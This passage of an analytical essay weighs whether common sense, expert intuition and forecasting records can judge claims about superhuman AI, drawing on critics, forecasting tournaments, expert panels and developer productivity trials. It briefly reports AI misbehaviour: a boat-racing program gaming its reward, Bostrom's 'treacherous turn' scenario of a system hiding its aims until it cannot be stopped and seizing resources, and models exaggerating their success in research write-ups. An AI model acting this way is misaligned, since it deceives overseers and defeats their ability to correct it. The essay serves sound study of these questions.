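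Cegłowski presumably has well-calibrated intuitions about cats and roommates, but he has had no feedback on whether a superintelligence's relation to humans would resemble Hawking's relation to his cat. MIRI draws the opposite conclusion from much the same examples, so the examples can't settle the question without an independent reason to think one comparison is better.

Cegłowski also has an argument that doesn't depend on what a superintelligence would be like. If people in strange robes came to his door and made a case he couldn't refute that a UFO was on its way, he would still turn them away, because everything else about them suggests a cult. He thinks belief in superintelligence also resembles a religion, with a godlike being, great urgency and a need for money. He knows, too, that he is easy to persuade. After listening to a late-night radio show about conspiracies, he would sometimes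 pull over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. Like Moore, he thinks it is more likely that an argument has a hidden flaw than that its incredible conclusion is true.

MIRI accepts that an idea that sounds cranky is somewhat less likely to be true, but thinks this counts for little once someone has heard the arguments. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, and anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. MIRI argues that an objection is useful only if it works better against false claims than against true ones. If the plant breeder Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, people could have dismissed him because hardly anyone had ever done so. Someone who reasons this way will fail to predict anything that happens for the first time. MIRI considers that acceptable when experiments are easy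 to run, but not when a single mistake could be fatal.

This is a good answer for listeners who can tell sound arguments from unsound ones. Cegłowski says he often can't, and such a listener can reasonably give more weight to who is speaking and what they stand to gain. Even so, the believers' appearance is much better evidence about them than about what a machine could do.

### Myth or normal technology?

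In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the writer Kevin Kelly lists five assumptions behind the fear of an AI takeover: that AI is getting smarter exponentially, that it will become a general-purpose intelligence like ours, that silicon can reproduce human intelligence, that intelligence can grow without limit, and that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems. He thinks the evidence favors the opposite views. For example, like Chilson and Schwitzgebel, he denies that intelligence has a single scale, so he thinks "smarter than humans" is meaningless. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do.

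Kevin Kelly's best argument is against what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Nobody can discover how cells age just by reading and thinking, because that takes experiments, and experiments on living cells last days, months or years. Similarly, physicists who were a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly agrees that AI will speed up science considerably, but he expects no instant discoveries.

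Some of his other arguments are weaker. He could find no evidence that AI's abilities were doubling at regular intervals, but METR's time horizon now doubles every few months, although it mostly measures software work. He also asks why humans couldn't already be near the limit of intelligence, since every physical quantity seems to have one. But intelligence could have a limit far above the human level, just as the speed of light is finite but far above the speed of any animal. He thinks a takeover by superhuman AI is very unlikely but not impossible.

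Some people remain sceptical even as AI has improved. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) writes that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. Although his title calls superintelligence a fairy tale, he argues that the necessary inventions are missing, not that the idea is absurd. Further progress in AI can therefore support or refute his claim.

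Narayanan and Kapoor offer the most developed alternative. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that it will change society through people and institutions, over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't mean minor. A new method first has to become a useful product, and people then have to change how they work. Electric generators made little difference to productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners had to redesign their factories before they gained much from electricity.

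Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the issue is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, thanks to knowledge and tools. They regard AI as another tool, so they compare it with people who use AI, not with people alone. They see no useful sense in which it will be more intelligent than people who use it.

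The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts much faster progress, answered them in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It cites a paper that parodies the usual arguments against superintelligence by using them to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. A long, thin snake is hard to compare with a person in size, but a jumbo jet is clearly larger. Similarly, Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, even though nobody can say whether he was smarter than Einstein.

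The AI Futures Project accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of judging the pace of adoption by the most cautious users, such as hospitals, which adopt a sepsis-prediction tool only after long meetings and an official decision. Yet it reports that 76% of doctors in one study were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. AI companies can also use their own systems for research without waiting for anyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor stress how much people use a technology, not just how many have tried it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

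Both sides rely mainly on evidence about familiar things, such as factories and hospitals, and disagree about which of them AI will resemble. Some critics look at motives instead. The post *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people, including the post's author, would like it to be true. Like Cegłowski's comparison with religion, this explanation might show why people hold a belief, but it is poor evidence about whether the belief is true.

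### What game engines show

Chess and Go programs are the best example of superhuman skill that people have lived with for years. In *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, Stafford refers to "commercial-grade superintelligence in chess".

People can predict that a superhuman chess engine will beat a human without predicting its moves. With a lead of 800 Elo points, the engine should win about a hundred games for each one it loses, and someone who barely knows the rules can be confident of the result. But no human can foresee all of its moves, because anyone who could would be able to play just as well by making the same moves. So the fact that nobody can say how a superintelligence would win some contest is not an objection to the claim that it would win.

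This doesn't establish that a superhuman AI would win. People trust chess engines because they have seen the results of a huge number of games, all played by the same rules and started with equal pieces. An engine that started with only its king and pawns would lose to any competent player, however well it calculated. Greater skill also doesn't help in every game. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), a perfect player can only draw against a sensible child. An AI system can be far better than people only at tasks where people fall far short of the best possible performance.

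Computers beat humans at chess because they are so much faster, but Narayanan and Kapoor think that few important tasks reward speed that much. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Luck limits how accurate forecasts can be, and they believe that trained people are already close to that limit.

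The AI Futures Project agrees that there is a limit, but sees no reason to expect it at the human level. Political pundits seemed to be the best forecasters until researchers identified "superforecasters" who did better, and teams with better methods then improved on their results. Similarly, the fastest human runs at about 25 miles per hour, far below the physical limit of the speed of light.

Forecasting contests can test the first prediction. If the best AI systems match trained teams for years without pulling ahead, that will suggest people were near the limit. A clear AI lead would refute the prediction.

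Persuasion is harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a study that tested, among other things, whether AI could persuade people to donate a £20 bonus to charity. They object that people often give to charity willingly, so success wouldn't show that an AI could talk anyone into doing something dangerous.

### One claim in five parts

Perhaps the best-known claim about superhuman AI is that a superintelligence with goals unlike ours would gain decisive power. Danaher (2015) summarises Bostrom's argument for this claim in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*. The argument is that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, and that most goals would give the system a reason to acquire resources, including ones that humans need.

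Assessing this claim requires judging at least five things, and intuition is better suited to some of them than to others.

| Part of the claim | Has experience calibrated intuition here? | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Computation: a computer could outperform the best humans at nearly all mental work | Hardly | Tests of AI systems; the brain is itself a physical system |
| Goals: it could have goals that conflict with ours | For people and animals, but not for programs | Experiments on existing AI systems |
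| Physical limits: the laws of nature would leave it a way to win | For everyday objects and actions | Well-tested physics; the time that experiments take |
| Speed: people would have too little time to respond | Hardly | Measured rates of AI progress and adoption |
| Institutions: companies, governments and armies would fail to stop it | Yes, against human rivals | The history of wars, firms and earlier technologies |

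In questions about computation, a feeling that machines will never do something deserves little weight, because researchers can often test whether machines do it, and the results have repeatedly surprised good forecasters.

Claims about a superhuman AI's goals are harder to judge. Cegłowski doesn't believe that a machine could discuss Shakespeare intelligently and care only about making paper clips, because he expects complex minds to have complex motives. The complex minds he has met do, but evolution produced all of them. MIRI answers that a corporation can pursue one simple goal, profit, in very complicated ways. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI rewarded a program for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. This shows that programs can end up with goals their makers didn't intend, but not how often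 that would happen in a superintelligence or how bad the results would be.

Bostrom argues that testing a system in a closed environment before release may not show whether it is safe, because a sufficiently intelligent system might behave well until people could no longer stop it. He calls this a "treacherous turn". Danaher compares this argument to a defence of belief in God. Some religious philosophers say that suffering which seems pointless may serve a purpose beyond human understanding, so nobody can infer that it really is pointless. In both cases, an appeal to a superior mind blocks an ordinary inference from how things seem to how they are.

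Danaher thinks the appeal could either discredit Bostrom's argument or make the danger look even worse. If a superintelligence is so far beyond us that we can learn nothing from years of good behaviour, it becomes harder to be confident about anything else it would do. Bostrom could answer that resources are useful for nearly any goal, so he can expect the system to want them without understanding its psychology. But that reasoning supports a general tendency much better than it supports a detailed prediction of how the system would behave.

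People can often calculate physical limits instead of relying on intuition. MIRI notes that all the computing power in the universe couldn't crack a 2,048-bit encryption key by trying every possibility. If Carroll is right that physicists know the laws behind everyday life, a superintelligence is unlikely to find an unknown force that could move ordinary objects. But known physics permits many machines that nobody has built, so these limits rule out only some of the ways a system might gain power.

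How fast AI improves depends heavily on the task. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero, a program that became better than any human at chess within hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on real roads can kill people. The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, and infers that self-driving cars took so long because AI learns inefficiently from data, which may change. Intuition helps little here because people badly underestimate exponential growth and can also overcorrect by assuming it will never stop.

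People have the most experience with institutions. They have seen governments break up monopolies and armies put down revolts, so they have real grounds for expecting that someone would switch the machine off. But this experience comes from dealing with human rivals. People who expect a shutdown also assume that the machine is in one place and that the danger would be noticed in time. Whether both are true depends on the answers about copying, goals and speed.

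All five parts of the claim have to be true, so it can't be more likely than its least likely part. This is a good sceptical argument, but a sceptic who judges one familiar part without considering the other four can underestimate the claim's probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that the first four parts are all true, and that institutions would fail against an ordinary human rival 5% of the time. Multiplying the two gives 1.5%. But the second number should be the chance that institutions would fail against a system for which the first four parts are true, which nobody has any experience to estimate. If that chance is 60%, the claim has a probability of 18%.

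Whether common sense applies therefore depends on the claim. It is a fairly good guide to whether companies in a race will neglect safety, because that question is mainly about companies. It also gives us good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would cure ageing in a week, and Kevin Kelly's point that experiments are slow supports that doubt. But if a claim about what a superintelligence would do with a whole galaxy sounds absurd, that is almost no evidence against it.

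## Are AI researchers' intuitions about AI any better?

People who work on a subject for years can acquire intuitions that nobody else has, as physicists did with electrons. AI researchers might likewise have a better sense of what AI will do than common sense provides. Kahneman and Klein's two conditions suggest that whether they do depends on the question. A researcher who changes a training method often sees within days whether the change helped, and can try again. But if she predicts what the best models will do in three years, she has to wait three years to find out whether she was right, and by then the models may work quite differently.

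One way to test researchers' intuitions is to see how often new AI abilities surprise them. A single surprise proves little, because an event that a forecaster correctly gives an 8.6% chance should happen about one time in twelve. If she correctly gives that chance to each of twelve independent events, there is a 66% chance that at least one will happen. If none of her unlikely events ever happened, she would be giving them too high a chance.

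A pattern of surprises in one direction is better evidence of poor calibration. A forecaster's median is the value she thinks the outcome is as likely to be above as below. If she is well calibrated, about half of all outcomes will be above her medians, and the chance that ten in a row will be is 1 in 1,024. But this assumes that the ten questions are unrelated. One advance in training can raise AI's scores on ten tests at once, and the ten surprises may then be little stronger evidence than one.

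It also matters that people wrote down their expectations beforehand, because recorded probabilities are much more useful than memories. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) complains about people who used to deny that AI could do something, say "of course it can" once it has, and then name some new feat that would really impress them. He recalls that twenty years ago he and his most sceptical colleagues would have said that the time to panic was when AI solved major mathematical problems. He admits that he was wrong about AI, but few people are so candid about what they used to think.

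### The 2022 persuasion tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and others were superforecasters. They made predictions and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

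| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, we could multiply their probabilities, which would give this combination a chance of about 0.003% according to the superforecasters and 0.2% according to the experts. But the results are closely related, since better language models raised all four. If they were as closely related as possible, the combination would be as likely as the least likely result, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The probability each group implicitly gave the combination is somewhere between these limits,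 so the superforecasters' expectations were clearly too low, and the experts' probably were too.

The experts' better figures may not reflect any special insight into AI. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also predicted that machines would remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but machines removed only 0.01 million. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect more of it, and the experts' AI forecasts were closer because AI advanced quickly.

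Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. So knowledge or practice does help people forecast, but knowing the field gave the experts no overall advantage over skilled outsiders.

The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose views on long-term risks to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The record so far therefore favours neither those who fear extinction nor those who dismiss the risk.

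People may not even have a stable intuition about extinction. When the institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for the odds as 1 in some number, and gave examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median answer was 1 in 15 million.

### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters did better with a shorter deadline. Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered an AI Digest survey about what would happen in AI in 2025, and Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the outcomes. Nearly three quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, though mostly five years or less. They were unusual in that half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. If even they underestimated progress, researchers with more ordinary views presumably did too.

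| Question | Value when the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
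| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

On four of the five benchmarks, the outcome was above the median forecast. Five coin tosses produce at least four heads 19% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a bias. Most of the errors were also modest, but the Cybench forecast was 20 points too low. Many people who explained their Cybench forecasts said only that the tasks looked hard, and had not extrapolated from earlier scores. Others expected AI companies to keep quiet about high scores because they might alarm the public. That was a mistake about how companies behave, and people's intuitions about companies ought to be fairly good.

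The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. The forecasters first underestimated progress and then overreacted to one large jump. Epoch's analyst made the second mistake too. He wrote in May 2025 that he expected a score clearly above 50%.

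About a third of the forecasters also gave ranges that they were 80% sure contained the right answer. On average over the seven questions, about 77% of these ranges contained it. The business students were much more overconfident on their hardest questions about savings, where they were 59% sure of answers that were right only 10% of the time. The forecasters' ranges were least reliable for revenue, where only 58% contained the true figure.

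As in the tournament, people's accuracy over a year was little help in judging whose longer-term forecasts were right. People who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 predicted the benchmark results about as well as people who expected it later.

### A panel that makes new forecasts every month

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI nearly every month. Not all of the experts are AI researchers. Of the 277 experts who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists and the rest were economists, people in industry and staff of policy institutes.

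That survey, which closed in September 2025, included a question about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one by 2025. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving another or substantially helping to solve it by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. The superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. About a year later, AI had helped to resolve one, and two months after that it proved another.

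Some of the more sceptical panelists had pointed out that only one problem had been solved in 25 years. If that rate continued, the probability of another solution would be about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The first two figures are almost exactly the experts' medians. This may be a coincidence, but it means that the typical expert expected AI to solve problems over the next five years at about the same rate as mathematicians had without it.

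The prize rules make this forecast harder to judge. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. Some panelists thought this made the earlier dates almost impossible, whatever AI could do, so their low figures partly reflected the rules.

LEAP's experts also underestimated AI on difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on one benchmark to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, a reader of the report noted that the score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. The experts' forecast for 2030 was clearly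 too low, but the jump was smaller than the percentages make it look.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from its first survey about how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

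A good forecaster often changes her estimate, but she shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the change. If she expects next year's news to raise her estimate, she should raise it now. A long series of upward revisions would therefore be a sign of a mistake, but a single one isn't. The revisions so far are also small and mixed. Among people who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowered it by that much.

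In one of LEAP's best-known questions, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and predicted what share of the panel would eventually choose each one as the best match. On average they expected 23% to choose rapid progress, which the Forecasting Research Institute at first presented as a 23% probability of rapid progress. Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is 99% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario should answer 30%, and so should someone who is only 51% sure. The institute accepted the criticism and corrected the wording in *Introducing LEAP*.

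Another objection was that even the "slow progress" scenario included household robots that make coffee and AI that handles about half of all day-long freelance programming jobs, so panelists who expected less had no scenario that matched their view. The institute answered that they could still pick the nearest one. The objection is now somewhat weaker for programming, because AI agents often finish tasks of that length.

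The 2026 question about artificial general intelligence avoids the problem with votes and probabilities. Respondents estimated how likely it is that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, defined roughly as affordable AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at almost all of their non-physical work. The median expert said 80% and, if it happens, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters also said 80% and expected it in 2047. Later surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute covered catastrophes (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*) and health and wealth (*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*). It will be years before anyone can check most of these answers.

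### Mathematics in 2026

The largest surprises came in mathematics, though some people had predicted them. Epoch AI introduced its *FrontierMath* project on open problems by noting that AI had struggled with high-school mathematics in mid-2024 but was solving problems meant for the best human experts by the end of 2025. Epoch thought AI would probably soon solve problems that no human had solved.

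It did so on a scale that hardly anyone predicted. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four. In September, AI and human mathematicians together resolved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, for the case where an outside force acts on the fluid. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results at once. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

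Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls being asked at dinner the evening before whether an AI proof was still several years away. He replied that one shouldn't be sure of such things any more. Henry Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, describes his mixed feelings when OpenAI announced a result on a problem he had worked on for a couple of years in graduate school. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens writes that he had considered one of the October results "complete science fiction". Xiaolei Wu found almost all the major open problems of his field on OpenAI's list, which he had expected to happen about a year later.

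On their own, these reactions are weak evidence. None of these mathematicians had recorded a probability, and those who felt stunned were perhaps more likely to write about it. Wu was also only a year out, which is not a bad error. When enough people make predictions, somebody will be right. One of Aaronson's readers, for example, had bet a penny that the Riemann hypothesis would be settled by the end of 2027. LEAP's figures are better evidence, because the panelists gave them in advance and nobody selected them for being wrong.

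The mathematicians were much better at judging mathematics than at judging AI. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) discusses several October results in his field. One showed that randomness gives no extra power to computers with very little memory, which specialists had never seriously doubted. Another proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for years and always believed the conjecture, though many of her colleagues had not. A third result, about quantum computers, was the opposite of what most specialists expected.

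Moshkovitz did not foresee how the proof would go. It depends on an error-correcting code that she called "some alien craziness", and she still suspects there is a proof that uses a more natural code.

AI's failures in mathematics were also common. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 major problems to produce the 372 results, some of which cover only special cases. A prediction that the model would fail on any one of these problems would have been right about nine times in ten. Only 21% of the 372 results were counterexamples, which a powerful computer might find by searching, and djbinder found that counterexamples made up a slightly smaller share of AI's results than of human ones.

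### When experts expected too much

AI researchers have also been far too optimistic. In 2015, Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, said his team was determined that his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence four and a half years later, but teenagers still learn to drive. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. Hospitals still need radiologists.

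These two quotations were memorable and aren't a sample of forecasts, so they can't tell us how often researchers overestimated AI. But they do show that knowing a technology well doesn't prevent large errors. Urmson and Hinton knew a great deal about what their systems could do, but had much less experience of how long it takes to make a system safe in rare situations, or to replace someone whose job includes many other tasks.

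Impressive results in one field can also lead people to expect too much in another. On 7 October 2026, the day after OpenAI released its 372 results, Epoch AI published a test of whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both exaggerated their success in their write-ups. Newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method.

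The underestimates mostly concern tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as benchmark questions and proofs. The overestimates mostly concern real-world work, where checking takes longer and mistakes do more harm. Epoch quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's similar observation that models become impressive as fast as optimists predict, but useful only as fast as pessimists predict. Revenue is an exception, because customers spent nearly twice as much on AI in 2025 as even an enthusiastic group of forecasters had expected.

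### Exponential blindness

Samuel Hammond's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) attributes the underestimates to something simpler, "exponential blindness", or exponential growth bias. In the experiments on exponential series, this bias led people to account for less than a fifth of the exponent.

The revenue forecasts are a good test because revenue was growing exponentially. Forecasters expected it to grow 3.4-fold from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, and it grew 6.5-fold. On a log scale, they predicted about two thirds of the growth (ln 3.4 / ln 6.5 ≈ 0.65), which is much better than people do in the laboratory. They understood exponential growth well enough but chose too low a rate. Many assumed that revenue would grow two- to threefold each year. Part of their starting figure was also out of date, from August 2024.

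Exponential blindness explains even less about benchmarks. A score can't exceed 100%, so it can't grow exponentially for long. The forecasters who overestimated SWE-bench scores did so partly because they expected them to keep rising quickly towards the maximum. The bias also wouldn't lead anyone to overestimate green technology or public concern about AI.

Hammond's main example is a preprint by University of Pennsylvania researchers, who argued that METR's time horizon was following an S-curve and would soon level off. On the day the preprint appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that continued the exponential trend, which in Hammond's view effectively debunked it. The new models are evidence against an early plateau, but they don't rule out a later one. A quantity that follows the standard S-curve and has reached 10% of its ceiling is only 10% below the exponential curve it resembled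 at first. The uncertainty in METR's measurements is far larger than that, so nobody could yet tell the two curves apart.

### Intuition against trend-fitting

Hammond's preference for extrapolation over impressions is better supported. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the participants with two simple rules that require no knowledge of the subject, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat either rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median did no better than extending the trend. The institute attributes the rules' success partly to the questions, many of which concerned things that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen.

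In LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon, experts seem to have expected the trend to continue for a few months and then slow sharply. In April 2026, the longest software tasks that a model could complete with 80% reliability took humans about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, almost exactly what a doubling every seven months would give. But the median forecast for reaching eight hours was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes only one and a quarter doublings, so the two forecasts together imply that progress would suddenly slow to about one doubling every three years, though the two medians may come from different people.

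Even the forecast for 2026 soon looked low. Within three weeks of the survey's start, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If that doubles every seven months, it will reach eight hours in early 2027. The superforecasters expected this in 2028 and the public in 2037. Experts could turn out to be right that growth will slow, but they would need more than a feeling that eight hours sounds like a lot to expect it so soon.

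Trend-fitting fails when people choose the wrong trend. Extrapolating from the number of famous problems solved each year would have given at most about four for 2026, and the sceptics on LEAP's panel made a similar mistake with the Millennium Prize Problems. Epoch looked instead at the difficulty of the problems AI could already solve, and correctly expected new discoveries soon, although that trend didn't show how many there would be. Choosing the right trend requires some understanding of the subject, so trend-fitting can't entirely replace expert judgment.

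In forecasts of measured abilities a year or two ahead, explicit extrapolation has done at least as well as expert intuition, and experts have generally done better when they used it. Extrapolation works less well just after a sudden jump, as with FrontierMath, or when a score is close to its maximum. Experts' intuitions have been most useful inside their own subjects, for instance about which conjectures are true. Neither method has been tested on whether a superintelligence would seize power, because there is no series of past cases to extrapolate from and nobody has had feedback on their intuitions about it.

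## Does releasing AI gradually keep human intuition up to date?

Until a superintelligence exists, people can practise their judgment only on the AI systems that come before it. If companies release AI in small enough steps, people might learn from each system roughly what to expect from the next.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued in 2023 that a gradual transition lets people experience the benefits and harms of AI for themselves. It also gives governments time to regulate and the economy time to adapt while mistakes still do fairly little damage. OpenAI added that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which makes it very hard to plan without experience.

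OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single leap. On that view, people can only practice for the leap by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous, as OpenAI did when it initially held back its early language model GPT-2. OpenAI now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, so it tries to make each one safe by learning from the one before. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* points out that the newer view suits OpenAI's commercial strategy, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but doesn't make it wrong.

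OpenAI now presents gradual release as one safeguard among several. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) still holds that society has to deal with each level of AI capability in turn, but adds that this isn't the company's only safety strategy. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote in September that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not make safe enough.

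Much of this concerns institutions. A company can fix a fault, and a government can pass a law, without anyone's intuition improving. Gradual release recalibrates intuition only if the steps are small, people find out quickly whether they judged the current system correctly, and later systems resemble earlier ones in whatever respect people are judging.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

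Programmers' intuition about AI should be easy to keep up to date, since they use AI for hours at a time and can see whether their code works. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they know how much it helps them. In this trial for METR, 16 developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid its use.

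The tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers had predicted that it would cut their time by 24% and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20%. On a task that takes an hour without AI, this is like believing that you finished in 48 minutes when you needed 71. Outside experts' predictions were even further off, with the 34 economists predicting a saving of 39% and the 54 machine learning specialists predicting 38%.

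The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, and their predictions for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). But they misjudged how much difference AI made. They did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long it would have taken under the other condition. They got quick feedback on their code but none on this comparison. The slowdown showed no clear sign of shrinking over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, the main AI tool in the trial.

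Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from these results. The developers knew their large, mature projects extremely well, so AI had less to contribute, and they used AI tools from the first half of 2025. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving the developers believed they had made.

METR (2026) then ran a second trial with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, although both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. One compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Between 30% and 50% of the developers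 held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

A developer who correctly learned in early 2025 that AI slowed her down might have been wrong to still believe it a year later. The more people rely on AI, the harder it is to compare their work with and without it to learn how much it helps.

One solution is to compare two AI models, so that nobody has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people were randomly assigned Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and tried to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Someone who had used only one of the models would find that figure hard to guess.

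Learning about such experiments may improve people's judgment more than using AI does. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of their work, the median reported gain was between 1.4-fold and 2-fold, depending on the wording. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR tentatively suggests that its staff knew about the first trial and corrected for it, though they may have overcorrected or may do different work.

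Some of AI's drawbacks also affect other people or appear later. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still benefiting from AI, but code review time, bugs and incidents had grown several times faster than those benefits. A colleague may not find a bug until weeks after a developer has seen AI write her code.

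### Are the steps small and alike?

As progress speeds up, a company can keep the improvement from one model to the next small only by releasing models more often. Suppose it releases one every six months. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, as it did for several years on METR's measure, each release multiplies that length by 1.8. If it doubles every 3.6 months, as more recent figures suggest, each release multiplies it by 3.2. To bring that back down to 1.8, the company would have to release a model about every three months, which would give people half as long to get used to each one.

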